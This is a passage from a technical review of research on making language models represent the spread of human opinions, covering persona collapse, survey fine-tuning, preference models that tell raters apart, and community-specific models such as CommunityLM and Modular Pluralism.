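Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model writes as an assistant playing a Democrat, whereas a base model writes as a Democrat directly. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes all of a model's output less varied, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

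*What Would GPT Click* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of where people first click on a web page. In 96 per cent of tasks, simulating the whole group at once came closer to the real results than simulating participants one at a time. It is therefore better to ask a post-trained model for the percentages when the only aim is to learn how a group is divided. There is more reason to use a base model for writing text in the voices of the group's members, but developers do not release the base versions of the most capable models.

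### Caricature and persona collapse

A model can exaggerate the difference between two groups if its answers vary too little within each group. Suppose 55 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B would answer yes to a question, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the model always gives each group's most common answer, everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no. This removes all disagreement within the groups and increases the difference between them tenfold, to 100 percentage points.

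*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measured how strongly simulated people's identities determine their answers. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but explained 60 to 69 per cent among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 per cent among real people and up to 67 per cent in a model. Such errors can compound when simulated people interact. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) put personas into simulated social networks and found that the persona instructions drove polarisation more than the demographic labels did.

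One might expect longer descriptions to produce more individual people. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested this with 1,144 invented personas, each defined by 26 traits ranging from age and politics to hobbies. Eight post-trained models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the results with the answers of 2,058 real Americans. They used three measures of spread:

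- **Coverage** is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person close to them.
- **Uniformity** measures whether the simulated people are spread out or clumped together. Random scatter scores about 0.5, and tight clumps score close to 1.
- **Complexity** estimates how many independent ways similar people differ from one another.

No model matched the real population on all three measures. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage, at 0.80, but its complexity was 7.3, about half the human value of 14.4. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, had a complexity of 22.3 and a coverage of 0.06, so its characters varied greatly but seldom resembled anyone in the sample. One Llama model with extra role-play training chose the middle option for 83.7 per cent of its answers. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues call this failure to keep personas distinct "persona collapse". Increasing the number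 of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to close the gap.

The models that followed their instructions most closely also exaggerated the differences between personas most. The researchers used rank correlation to check whether personas described as high, neutral or low on a trait scored in that order. They measured the gap between the high and low personas with Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the spread within the groups. Every model with a rank correlation above 0.9 had a d above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7.

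Xiao, Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with ordinary differences between human groups, which are usually below 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, because people selected as high or low on a trait should differ a lot on it. If we sort normally distributed scores into thirds, the top and bottom thirds differ by a d of about 4. The models' figures still exceed that, some by a factor of three.

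When the same personas judged 131 moral dilemmas, political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers, so the personas were not political caricatures there. Besides the different questions, a likely reason for the contrast with *When Synthetic Users Fail* is that a trait has less influence when the prompt contains many others. Zhou and colleagues found that a trait statement inserted into a full profile kept only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect it had on a base model when it stood alone. Models may therefore exaggerate a viewpoint when the prompt is short and barely express it when the prompt is long.

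Easily recognised persona traits appear most often in the models' output. The eight models' short self-introductions included the persona's gender 89 per cent of the time, its politics 57 per cent and its social class 23 per cent.

*The Chameleon's Limit* has two important gaps. It tested no base models, so it cannot show how much of the collapse comes from post-training. Its invented personas also came from many countries, while the people in the comparison were all American. However, when Qwen3-32B received the real participants' profiles, its answers still formed separate clusters.

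### Generating personas to cover the whole range

People testing a product or policy may care more about whether a view appears at all than about how common it is. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for "support coverage", meaning a set of simulated people whose answers cover all the possible responses, including rare ones.

The generator is a program that takes a short description of a group, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London", and a few dimensions on which people might differ. It assigns each person a position on those dimensions, then has a language model write a full description of each one. To improve the program, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. Each version created 25 simulated people per questionnaire and scored well if their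 answers to its questions were spread widely.

On ten new questionnaires, the best generator covered 82 per cent of the possible range. Characters drawn from a large collection based on US demographic statistics covered 73 per cent, and a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten to be more diverse covered 65 per cent. On a personality questionnaire answered by 1,000 real people, the best generator covered 62.9 per cent of the human range, against 51.5 per cent for the demographic collection. In that test, 98 per cent of the generator's characters stayed within the human range.

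Covering every view does not determine how common each one should be. A generator that produced equal numbers of legalisers, supporters of medical use and prohibitionists would cover the marijuana debate perfectly and still be 0.27 away from a public that splits 60/30/10. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a user can resample the personas to match any target, here by counting each legaliser 1.8 times, each supporter of medical use 0.9 times and each prohibitionist 0.3 times. The user must know the real shares to do this, and no weighting can add a view that none of the personas holds.

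The method also relies on language models at every stage. One model proposes the dimensions and writes the questions, and another writes the characters and answers for them. If the first model omits a dimension that matters to some group, the method does not reward the generator for covering it. The comparison with real people partly addresses this concern, but it examined personality rather than opinions.

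Simpler methods also produce varied answers. In tests by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, random everyday descriptions, such as someone with a cat named George, usually produced a wider range of answers than labels for race, gender or age. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions in English, Chinese and Japanese, with matching cultural details, and got more varied answers than persona prompts gave. They did not test whether the Chinese answers matched the opinions of people in China.

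### Whose voice the persona has

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson object that prompting a model with a demographic label often produces an outsider's idea of the group. Web text seldom includes its author's demographic details. A blind person writing about immigration has little reason to mention being blind, and much of the text that does mention blind people is by sighted authors. A prompt that says "a person with impaired vision" may therefore lead the model to imitate how sighted people describe blind people.

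One study compared answers from four 2023 models, prompted to respond as members of 16 demographic groups, with answers from real members and from outsiders imitating them. It recruited 3,200 participants and used six measures of similarity. When asked what life is like for someone in the group, the models were significantly closer to the imitators than to the members in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model wrote that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances" of the border. The effect did not appear for every group or question, and it was absent when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

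The models' answers were also less varied than the members' own on nearly every measure. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its text incoherent before it became as varied in meaning as the human answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining loss, which they argue rewards the most likely answer. But pretraining tends to teach a model to give answers about as often as they appear in its training text, so it does not by itself remove rarer ones. Post-training is a more plausible cause, though the study included no base models to test this. The argument about outsiders' descriptions is stronger because it applies even to a model that has learned its training text perfectly.

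One alternative to an identity label is a cue that members of the group produce themselves, such as a name. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson gave the models names like Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man", the answers were often closer to those of Black participants, though there were exceptions and the change helped less for White names.

A more ambitious approach is to give the model a life story to answer from. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) created these stories by having base models answer a series of interview questions in character, while a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. They matched the finished interviews to real survey participants and tested the personas on questions that a group's members and outsiders answer differently. Democrats, for example, rate Democrats as more moral and intelligent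 than Republicans rate them. A model that only repeats a shared stereotype of Democrats would give similar ratings whichever party it spoke for.

Real Democrats and Republicans differed by an average of 1.63 points in their ratings of Democrats. Mistral-Small produced a gap of 0.05 when prompted with a list of traits that included party, 1.00 with a one-answer life story, and 1.02 with a full interview. The stories recovered most of the real difference, and the longer format added little to this result. Consistency mattered more in another test, about how people think the other party sees them, where rejecting contradictory answers reduced the distance from real responses by 41 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans.

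A simulation can come close to the real gap between parties and still understate how much opinions vary within them. Kang, Moon and colleagues also gave the stories to GPT-4o, a post-trained model, using a method from Park and colleagues. The resulting gap was 1.26, the closest to the human figure among the methods above, but Cohen's d was 3.63, compared with 2.21 for real people. Dividing each gap by its d gives the spread of opinion within parties, which was about half as large in the simulation as among real people.

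This evidence answers the objection for Democrats and Republicans, who write a great deal about themselves and each other. It is less reassuring about non-binary people and people with impaired vision, for whom Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found the problem. The model also invented the life stories. If it learned about a group mostly from outsiders, a long and consistent story could repeat those outsiders' mistakes in more detail.

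Real interviews avoid that risk, but they require the participation that simulation was meant to replace. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that this participation matters even if the simulation is accurate, because others have long spoken for disabled people and some other groups. Wang and colleagues accept simulated people more readily as a supplement, for instance in a pilot study or when the questions could distress real participants.

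## Training one model to keep viewpoints apart

A persona prompt does not change the model, so it can only draw on what the model already associates with a kind of person. Further training can add new evidence, such as real people's answers with a record of who gave them. Pooled reward learning discards that record and gives each answer a single score. Other training methods identify who answered by using the name of a group, a sample of the person's earlier answers, or a list of numbers that represents the person.

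### Fitting the answers of surveyed groups

The most direct method trains a model on poll results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled 3,362 questions from American surveys into a dataset called SubPOP. Each training example contains a question, the name of one of 22 groups, such as people living in the South, and the share of that group who chose each option. The model reads the question and the group's name and gives a probability to each option's letter. Training minimises the average, over questions and groups, of

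Σ p(y | question, group) ln [p(y | question, group) / q(y | question, group)]

where p is the group's real share for option y and q is the model's probability. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces each group's shares.

Labelling answers with the group's name keeps the views apart by letting the model learn each group's split. On marijuana, liberal Democrats split 80/17/3 between full legalisation, medical use only and prohibition, and conservative Republicans split 38/43/19. A model trained equally on both sets of answers without labels would do best by predicting the average, 59/30/11, which is a total variation distance of 0.21 from either group. Training on full shares also matters, because a model that learned only each group's most common answer would predict medical use only for every conservative Republican, a distance of 0.57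 from their real answers. Each group supplies the same number of examples, so small groups influence the training as much as large ones.

Suh and colleagues tested four base models on OpinionQA questions from surveys they had kept out of training. For Llama-3-70B, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.138 with the best prompt and 0.094 after training. Predicting equal shares for every option would give 0.178, and two samples of real respondents differ by 0.031. Across the four models, training reduced the distance by 32 to 40 per cent compared with the best prompt. The paper's headline figure of 46 per cent is higher than its own table of distances supports. The models improved by similar amounts on a survey run by a different institution.

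A model could improve in this way by learning what Americans think in general and ignoring the labels. To test for this, the researchers compared each education group's real answers with a model's answers under every education label. After training, the distance between the two sets of answers grew as the label moved further from the true one, as it does between real groups. There was no such pattern before training. The training data included only two of the six education groups.

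Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a much smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, on OpinionQA without group labels, so it could learn how common each view is among the public but not who holds it. Its mean Wasserstein distance on unseen questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13, compared with 0.17 when the original model's temperature was adjusted by the same amount for every question. Jo split the questions at random, so some of the unseen ones were probably very similar to training questions. But when Jo trained on one topic and tested on another, the distance still fell for almost every pair of topics. For example, training on questions about COVID helped with questions about trust in institutions.

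The trained model lost some general knowledge, scoring lower than before on almost all of the 15 exam subjects that Jo plotted. More importantly for anyone building a chatbot, Jo saw no difference between its written replies and the original model's on eight open questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Jo's explanation is that the training affected only the option letters. This was an informal reading of one small model's replies, but it suggests that a model can learn the public's percentages and still give everyone the same written answer.

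Training on written answers did change how the model wrote. Jo trained a separate copy on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people respond to prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read". On new questions, the total variation distance fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. This copy scored better on the knowledge exam, but it left about one in three short stories unfinished and often told jokes without a punchline, probably because it had learned to stop after a few words.

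### Spectrum Tuning

Survey training teaches a model about particular questions and groups. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) aimed to teach the more general skill of inferring, from a description and a few examples, what a source is likely to produce next. They compiled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, including opinion surveys, individuals' ratings of chatbot replies, poems in a given form and random draws of numbers. Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by inputs and outputs in random order, often all from one person.

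The model predicts each output from everything before it, and the loss counts only the outputs:

L = −Σ ln q(output k | description, earlier examples, input k)

In the population where 60 per cent want both legal marijuana and shorter prison sentences and 40 per cent want neither, the best prediction is 60 to 40 if a sequence begins with the marijuana question. If the person's answer about prison sentences comes first, the model should predict the marijuana answer with near certainty. The same loss therefore trains the model to spread its probability across answers when the sequence contains little information about the speaker, and to concentrate it when there is more. The researchers also left out the description in a fifth of the sequences so that the model would learn to work from examples alone.

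They trained the base versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on tasks from sources outside the training data. The table shows averages over the three models. Its second column uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also 0 when two sets of shares are identical. The last two columns give the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts at tasks with many correct answers.

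| Version of the model | Divergence from the target shares | Valid answers, description only | Valid answers, description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Developer's post-trained version | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |

The base models seldom produced a valid answer when given only a description, and the developers' post-trained versions produced valid answers but kept repeating them. Spectrum Tuning avoided both problems. Its effect on opinions was more modest. In 21 comparisons of answer shares, most of them based on human responses, it came closer to the target than the base model in 10, tied in 10 and did worse in 1. On GlobalOpinionQA, the divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, but did not fall for Qwen. The developers' versions had divergences of 0.163 to 0.274. Most of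 Spectrum Tuning's advantage over them therefore comes from the base model. Spectrum Tuning preserves that advantage and makes it available to users who only describe what they want.

Much of the result depends on the choice of data. When the researchers trained on a small subset of their own data, the average divergence was 0.086, compared with 0.111 for an equally small set of tasks with single right answers. When they started from the developers' post-trained versions, the average divergence again reached 0.069. This suggests that training can at least partly reverse the narrowing of answers caused by post-training, which fits the earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture can remove a political lean.

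Models trained this way are poor substitutes for an ordinary assistant. On general tests, they did about as well as base models and worse than the developers' versions. They also often failed to follow requirements such as "in five words".

### Preference models that tell raters apart

A reward model can also keep viewpoints apart if its input includes information about the rater. The simplest way is to add a group label, so that the same answer can score high for one group and low for another. Group preference optimisation, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead gives the model a few examples of a group's preferences and trains it to predict which answers that group will prefer on a new question.

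*Variational preference learning* requires neither labels nor groups. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, need only know which comparisons came from the same person. An encoder reads a few of that person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a code z, a short list of numbers. The reward model then scores each answer using the code:

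P(A preferred to B | z) = e^r(A, z) / (e^r(A, z) + e^r(B, z))

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise, averaged over people and comparisons,

E[ln P(choice | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | the person's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution, E is the average over codes drawn from q, and p is a fixed distribution used as a starting assumption. The first term rewards codes that help predict the person's choices. The second penalises codes that are far from the starting assumption, which discourages the encoder from memorising each rater.

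Suppose that 60 raters choose answer X over answer Y 95 per cent of the time, and 40 raters choose Y 95 per cent of the time. X wins 59 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so a reward model trained on them scores X 0.36 higher than Y. If the reward model is also given a code for each rater's type, it can score X 2.94 higher than Y for the first type and 2.94 lower for the second. A language model trained on these scores can argue for X with one user and for Y with another. But if people who share a label or code disagree, ordinary reinforcement learning will still favour the majority among them, as it does with pooled ratings.

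Comparisons also do not determine the scale of the rewards, so scores may be far larger for some codes than for others and distort the training of a shared model. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average probability that the person would prefer the answer to the alternatives. This average always lies between 0 and 1 and amounts to a Borda count for one person.

Their language tests used simulated users. One always preferred the more helpful response and another the more honest one, and the researchers removed pairs on which all users agreed. With Llama-2-7B, a pooled reward model predicted 47 per cent of the choices and the new method 76 per cent. With the older and smaller GPT-2, the new method's accuracy fell from 75 per cent with two kinds of user to 61 per cent with four. These results show that an encoder can detect a simple hidden rule from a handful of comparisons.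 Real people follow many overlapping rules and apply them inconsistently, so their preferences should be much harder to infer.

The objective also doesn't penalize a code that carries no information about the rater, so the reward model may learn to ignore the code. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this can happen when preference data are sparse and the reward model is very flexible. The method then reverts to a single pooled reward. To prevent this, they create an imaginary opposite for each rater, with every choice reversed, and use the mirrored pair to guide the encoder.

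Wu and Bodhwani also mention PAL, a 2024 framework that represents differing preferences inside the preference model instead of averaging them first. These reward models don't generate text, so developers must still train a language model on the scores and supply the right label or code whenever somebody uses it.

### Making the author an input

Viewpoints could also stay separate from the start if a language model knew who had written each document. Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Large Human Language Models*, propose adding the author to the ordinary prediction task:

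P(text | H) = Π P(token i | earlier tokens, H)

H stands for the information the model has about the author, such as traits, circumstances or previous writing. Training still raises the probability of the next token, and the trained model continues a text as that author might.

Soni and colleagues argue that without H, a model treats text by many people as if one universal author had written it. That seems too strong, since a base model can infer a good deal about the author from the text so far, as the persona mixture account describes. Their better point is that ordinary pretraining treats separate documents by the same author as unrelated. If a woman writes to one newspaper about marijuana and to another about prisons, an author-conditioned model could use the first letter to predict the second, and so learn directly which opinions the same people hold.

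Experiments with smaller models have shown that information about the author improves prediction. In 2019, Delasalles and colleagues represented each author as a list of numbers that changes over time, which lowered perplexity by 10 points on collections of news and scientific text. In 2022, Soni and colleagues modified GPT-2 to use an author's earlier social media posts, which lowered perplexity by up to 20 points and made the model better at detecting a writer's stance. But lower perplexity is weak evidence that a model has learned an author's viewpoints, because information about the author's vocabulary and favourite subjects also makes the next word easier to predict.

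Soni and colleagues add that H should describe more than group membership, since people belong to groups to different degrees, and that it should change over time. Training such a model requires large amounts of text linked to identifiable people, and Soni and colleagues warn that others could misuse this sensitive information.

*SociaLLM*, a proposal by Leventov, goes further and gives a model three separate streams of text: the current conversation, what the user has previously written and read, and the previous messages of the person the user is talking to. The training data would be chats and forums in which every message has a timestamp and a stable author. Separate histories might help a model distinguish a person's own opinions from those the person is arguing against. Leventov estimates that training would cost between 2 and 15 times as much as training an ordinary model. When he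 published the proposal, nobody had trained such a model, and he had not worked out the design in detail.

### Ways of describing a person

All these methods depend on how they describe people to the model. A demographic label is easy to collect and check, but it hides disagreement within the group. Two alternatives use what a person has said instead.

Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, used collaborative filtering, a method from film recommendation systems. They put the OpinionQA answers of 18,339 people on a scale from 0 to 1 and gave every person and every question a list of 16 numbers. Training adjusts these lists so that multiplying each of a person's numbers by the matching number for a question, then adding the results, comes close to that person's answer. People who answer alike get similar lists, even if they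 have never answered the same question. A small additional network then turns a person's list into an input for a language model, which is left unchanged.

The table shows how often the system correctly predicted a person's answers, given different information about them. The party column uses the average list for everyone in the person's party, and the cluster column uses the average list for everyone in the person's opinion cluster, one of six.

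| Language model | Traits in an ordinary prompt | Party average | Cluster average | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 33% | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 34% | 56% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-J-6B | 32% | 56% | 56% | 62% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 38% | 53% | 54% | 61% |

Li, Peris and colleagues emphasise the large improvement over prompting, but the prompted models had no training on the survey. Most of the improvement remains when the trained system is given only a person's party. Information about the individual adds 5 to 8 percentage points over party alone. Using the six clusters instead of party improves accuracy by 0.1 to 1.4 points, which is little support for the idea that the clusters reveal groups that party labels miss. The individual lists also need a fair amount of data. For people outside the training set, accuracy was about 40 per cent with one known answer and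 51 to 55 per cent with twenty.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes each rater in plain language instead of a list of 16 numbers, which the rater could not interpret. One language model reads some of a rater's past judgements and writes a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. A second model learns to predict the rater's other judgements from the profile. A profile that stressed individual liberty led to a 92 per cent prediction that refusing a vaccine is "moral", while one that stressed the collective good led to a 94 per cent prediction of "immoral".

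They measured how informative a description is by how much it reduces the prediction loss. If the loss is 1.00 with no information about the rater, 0.80 with the rater's own examples and 0.85 with a profile based on them, the profile has kept 0.15/0.20, or 75 per cent, of the useful information. On the four largest of their six datasets, the profiles kept more than 70 per cent. In one of those four, however, the researchers used each of about 4,500 values, rights and duties in place of an individual rater.

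Raters' own examples were generally the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics, except on OpinionQA, where demographics included political affiliation and predicted answers better than the profiles did. Written profiles therefore seem most useful for judgements that don't follow party lines, such as whether a comment is toxic. People can also read their own profile and correct it, which may well be necessary because different values can lead to the same judgement. Someone who wants marijuana legalised may care about personal freedom or about overcrowded prisons, and a profile writer who sees only that answer has to guess which.

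### Why a cluster need not be a community

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues also clustered raters by assigning each one to whichever of a few profiles best predicted that person's judgements. Two clusters kept 51 per cent of the useful information on OpinionQA and 60 per cent on a dataset of toxicity ratings. In OpinionQA, the clusters largely matched self-described liberals and conservatives. In the toxicity data, four clusters cut across every demographic group almost evenly. The simplest split in that data separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from those with a low one. These raters may have nothing else in common, and probably don't think of themselves as a group.

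Clusters can predict people's views well even when a population contains no distinct groups. Suppose that support for strict drug laws is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If we split the population at the midpoint and predict each person's position from the average of their half, we explain 75 per cent of the variation. Six equal clusters explain 97 per cent. Yet the boundaries are arbitrary, because two people just either side of one are closer in their views to each other than to people at the far end of their own clusters.

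A cluster can also reflect how people answer surveys. Li, Peris and colleagues found six clusters, and members of one overwhelmingly gave the strongest answer to two immigration questions. They said that admitting more legal immigrants should be a top priority and that reducing illegal immigration would do "a great deal" to reduce inequality. These members may share a coherent position, or they may just tend to pick strong answers. Predictive accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

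Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether clusters remain stable when researchers resample the data, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they add anything beyond simple descriptors or a few known answers. They also say people should validate any values attributed to a cluster. Without such checks, a model that represents "cluster 3" may represent a group that exists only in the analysis.

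### Views that nobody collected

All these training methods learn from recorded answers, so they can't distinguish two populations whose records are identical. Suppose a survey about marijuana offers only full legalisation and medical use. In one town, 55 per cent want full legalisation, 33 per cent medical use only and 12 per cent a ban, and those who want a ban choose medical use as the closest option. In another town, 55 per cent want full legalisation, 45 per cent medical use only and nobody wants a ban. Both surveys record 55 and 45 per cent, so any training procedure will produce the same model for both towns, whatever loss function it uses.

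The model may still be able to argue for a ban, because its pretraining data included such arguments. But the survey contains no information about how many people in the first town would agree, or why. Cross-entropy training can make this omission worse. If "ban" is an available answer, any probability the model gives it raises the loss, so training pushes that probability towards zero.

SubPOP's success with unfamiliar groups does not contradict this, because the training data already included those groups' views under other labels. After training, one of its models improved nearly as much on age groups, which were not among the training labels, as on the groups that were. Older and younger Americans had still taken part in the surveys, and their answers had counted towards the shares for Democrats, Southerners and other groups.

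Preference training has the same limitation because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, raters cannot choose a viewpoint that is missing from the candidate answers. Language models often write those answers. If the model never argues for a ban on marijuana, a rater who wants one has to choose between two answers that both support some form of legalization. A reward model with a separate code for that rater would learn only which answer the rater disliked less.

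## Separate models for separate communities

People can express their views more freely in their own articles and posts than through surveys or candidate answers, so some researchers train a separate model on each community's writing and use it to represent that community. Someone then has to decide how to combine the models and whether each one fairly represents the people whose writing it was trained on.

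### Two models of American politics

Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) built an early pair of community models in *CommunityLM* by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Democrats and another on the same number by Republicans. They inferred each user's party from the politicians that user followed. The tweet data ended on 10 April 2020, the day an American National Election Studies survey began asking 3,080 adults to rate 30 people and groups from 0 to 100.

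For each of the 30, both models wrote 1,000 continuations of a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the", and a classifier scored each continuation as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers then checked whether the model with the higher average score matched the party that gave the higher ratings in the survey. It did in 97.3 per cent of cases, or about 29 of the 30. Always guessing "Democrats" would have been right for 21. Scoring the tweets that contained a surname gave the right answer for 28, and so did prompting GPT-3 to answer as a Democrat or a Republican.

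The advantage over these simpler methods was therefore about one item, and it depended on the prompt. With the name alone as the prompt, accuracy fell to 84.7 per cent. Between 65 and 70 per cent of the generated tweets appeared word for word in the training data, so the models often worked like a search engine. The test checked only which party was warmer toward each item, not by how much. The models did preserve some disagreement within a party. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's most likely next words were "liar" (3.0 per cent), "joke" (2.7 per cent) and "hero" (2.1 per cent).

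Later researchers extended the idea to other communities. *Community-Cross-Instruct* (2024) warns that raw community text contains noise and off-topic discussion, so it tunes models instead on instructions paired with responses that express each community's perspective. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes models for individual states, metropolitan areas and congressional districts.

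### One question through Modular Pluralism

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) combined community models with a larger general model. They fine-tuned six versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, three on left, centre and right-leaning news and three on social media with the same leanings. For each version they trained only a small set of additional weights. The larger model needs no further training, so it can be a commercial one such as ChatGPT.

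Suppose a user asks what the marijuana law should be, and each community model writes a comment. The table gives invented probabilities for the larger model's answer after it reads each comment separately.

| Comment from | Fully legal | Medical only | Not legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Centre news | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Right-leaning news | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Left-leaning social media | 85% | 13% | 2% |
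| Centre social media | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Right-leaning social media | 40% | 40% | 20% |

For Overton pluralism, the larger model reads all six comments together and writes one response. In the researchers' tests, the final responses reflected 51 per cent of the comments. At that rate, a ban mentioned in only one comment would be left out about half the time, unless the larger model added it on its own.

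For steerable pluralism, the larger model picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and uses it to write the answer. If a user asks for a conservative's view, it might pick the comment from the model trained on right-leaning news. Sampled answers would split 35/43/22, only 0.03 from the real split among conservative Republicans. With greedy decoding, every answer would support medical use only.

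For distributional pluralism, the system averages the rows:

d = Σ wᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the larger model's distribution after reading comment i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Equal weights give 60/30/10. If the two right-leaning models get weights of 0.3 each and the others 0.1 each, the result is 51/35/14. Feng and colleagues suggest basing the weights on population figures, such as the shares of registered Democrats and Republicans, but their experiments used equal weights by default.

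The averages also depend on how the larger model reads each comment. If four comments argue for full legalisation, two argue for medical use, and the larger model simply picks the position each one argues for, the average is 67% for full legalisation, 33% for medical use and 0% for a ban, even if many people in the right-leaning communities want a ban.

### What the community models add

Feng and colleagues measured Overton pluralism as the share of relevant human values that a response reflected, and reported an average relative improvement of 68.5 per cent. Coverage rose from 17 to 29 per cent with Llama-2-13B as the larger model, and from 19 to 36 per cent with the 70B version. It fell from 17 to 15 per cent with the 7B version, which is no larger than the community models.

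In the steering test on OpinionQA, the system using ChatGPT matched a group's most common answer 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for the best alternative. On GlobalOpinionQA, ChatGPT's Jensen–Shannon distance from national survey answers fell from 0.39 with a prompt asking for diversity to 0.32 with the community models. A base model given the same prompt but no community models scored 0.34, so a large part of the gain only offsets the narrowing that post-training causes.

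Some of the gain may come from averaging alone. Averaging six distributions usually gives a flatter result than any one of them, which helps an overconfident model even if the comments contain nothing specific to a community. The study did not test this with a control that used six comments from an ordinary model.

To test whether the system can accommodate an under-represented community, the researchers added a seventh model trained on descriptions of Asian or African cultural norms. The African model reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7 per cent, and the Asian model reduced it for Japan and India by 5.2 per cent. The distances started at about 0.3, so they fell by roughly 0.02. Accuracy for other countries stayed about the same. However, when the researchers mixed in cultural models for every continent, the system became worse at matching American groups in OpinionQA.

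All these models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer general models may gain less from the comments of a 7B model.

### Replacing the community models

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) later compared Modular Pluralism with other methods on health questions, using eight post-trained models. With all eight, a simple prompt asking for diverse perspectives covered more values than Modular Pluralism did. ChatGPT's coverage was 32 per cent with the prompt, 27 per cent with no special instruction and 18 per cent with Modular Pluralism. However, the measure favours long answers, and ChatGPT's answers averaged 11.6 sentences with the prompt and 5.2 with Modular Pluralism.

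Shetty and colleagues also replaced the six community models with Mistral-7B, prompted without fine-tuning to play six roles of the kind that might advise on a health question. The fine-tuned models' comments covered 47.8 per cent of the values, compared with 44.2 per cent for the six prompted roles and 49.4 per cent when there were ten. Training on community text therefore contributed little to the range of values in the comments. It may still have made each comment more faithful to its community, which coverage does not measure.

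Two successors combine comments in the same three ways but get them from different sources. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces EthosAgents, which has a language model invent several personas for each question. Each persona has a core value, an ethical framework and a stake in the matter. For example, one might be a public health official who reasons from collective wellbeing.

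*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses one model and a list of 31 values, including tradition, fairness and karma. A classifier picks the six values most relevant to the question. The model then writes a comment for each value while the system adds a direction for that value to the model's activations. The system adds the smallest amount that triggers a detector for the value.

The table shows results on Modular Pluralism's own test sets, with Llama-2-13B as the larger model.

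| Method | Values covered | Accuracy when steered | Distance from target shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | 22.2% | 34.5% | 0.56 |
| EthosAgents | 30.0% | 37.7% | 0.38 |
| VISPA | 30.3% | 37.3% | 0.25 |

These figures probably overstate the progress. Feng and colleagues reported 29 per cent coverage for the same larger model, which would put all three methods almost level. They also reported distances of 0.24 and 0.29 on their two distributional tests. The later researchers tested steering and distance on only the first 1,000 cases, which may explain part of the discrepancy. EthosAgents also used newer and stronger models to write its personas and comments. Shetty and Naseem are co-authors of all three follow-up papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

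VISPA also represents values, such as benevolence, instead of communities. Two groups that both value fairness may want opposite drug laws. A long list of values doesn't guarantee that the less familiar ones appear in the answer. In the Overton tests, "harmfulness" ranked first in 35 per cent of situations, while Ubuntu, an African ethic of mutual dependence, never ranked first and reached the top six in only 0.7 per cent.

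### Learned weights over personas and examples

Mixture of Personas, from Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, leaves the language model unchanged and learns which prompts to give it. Each prompt combines a persona with an example of something a person in the population wrote:

p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ p(y | persona k, example j, x)

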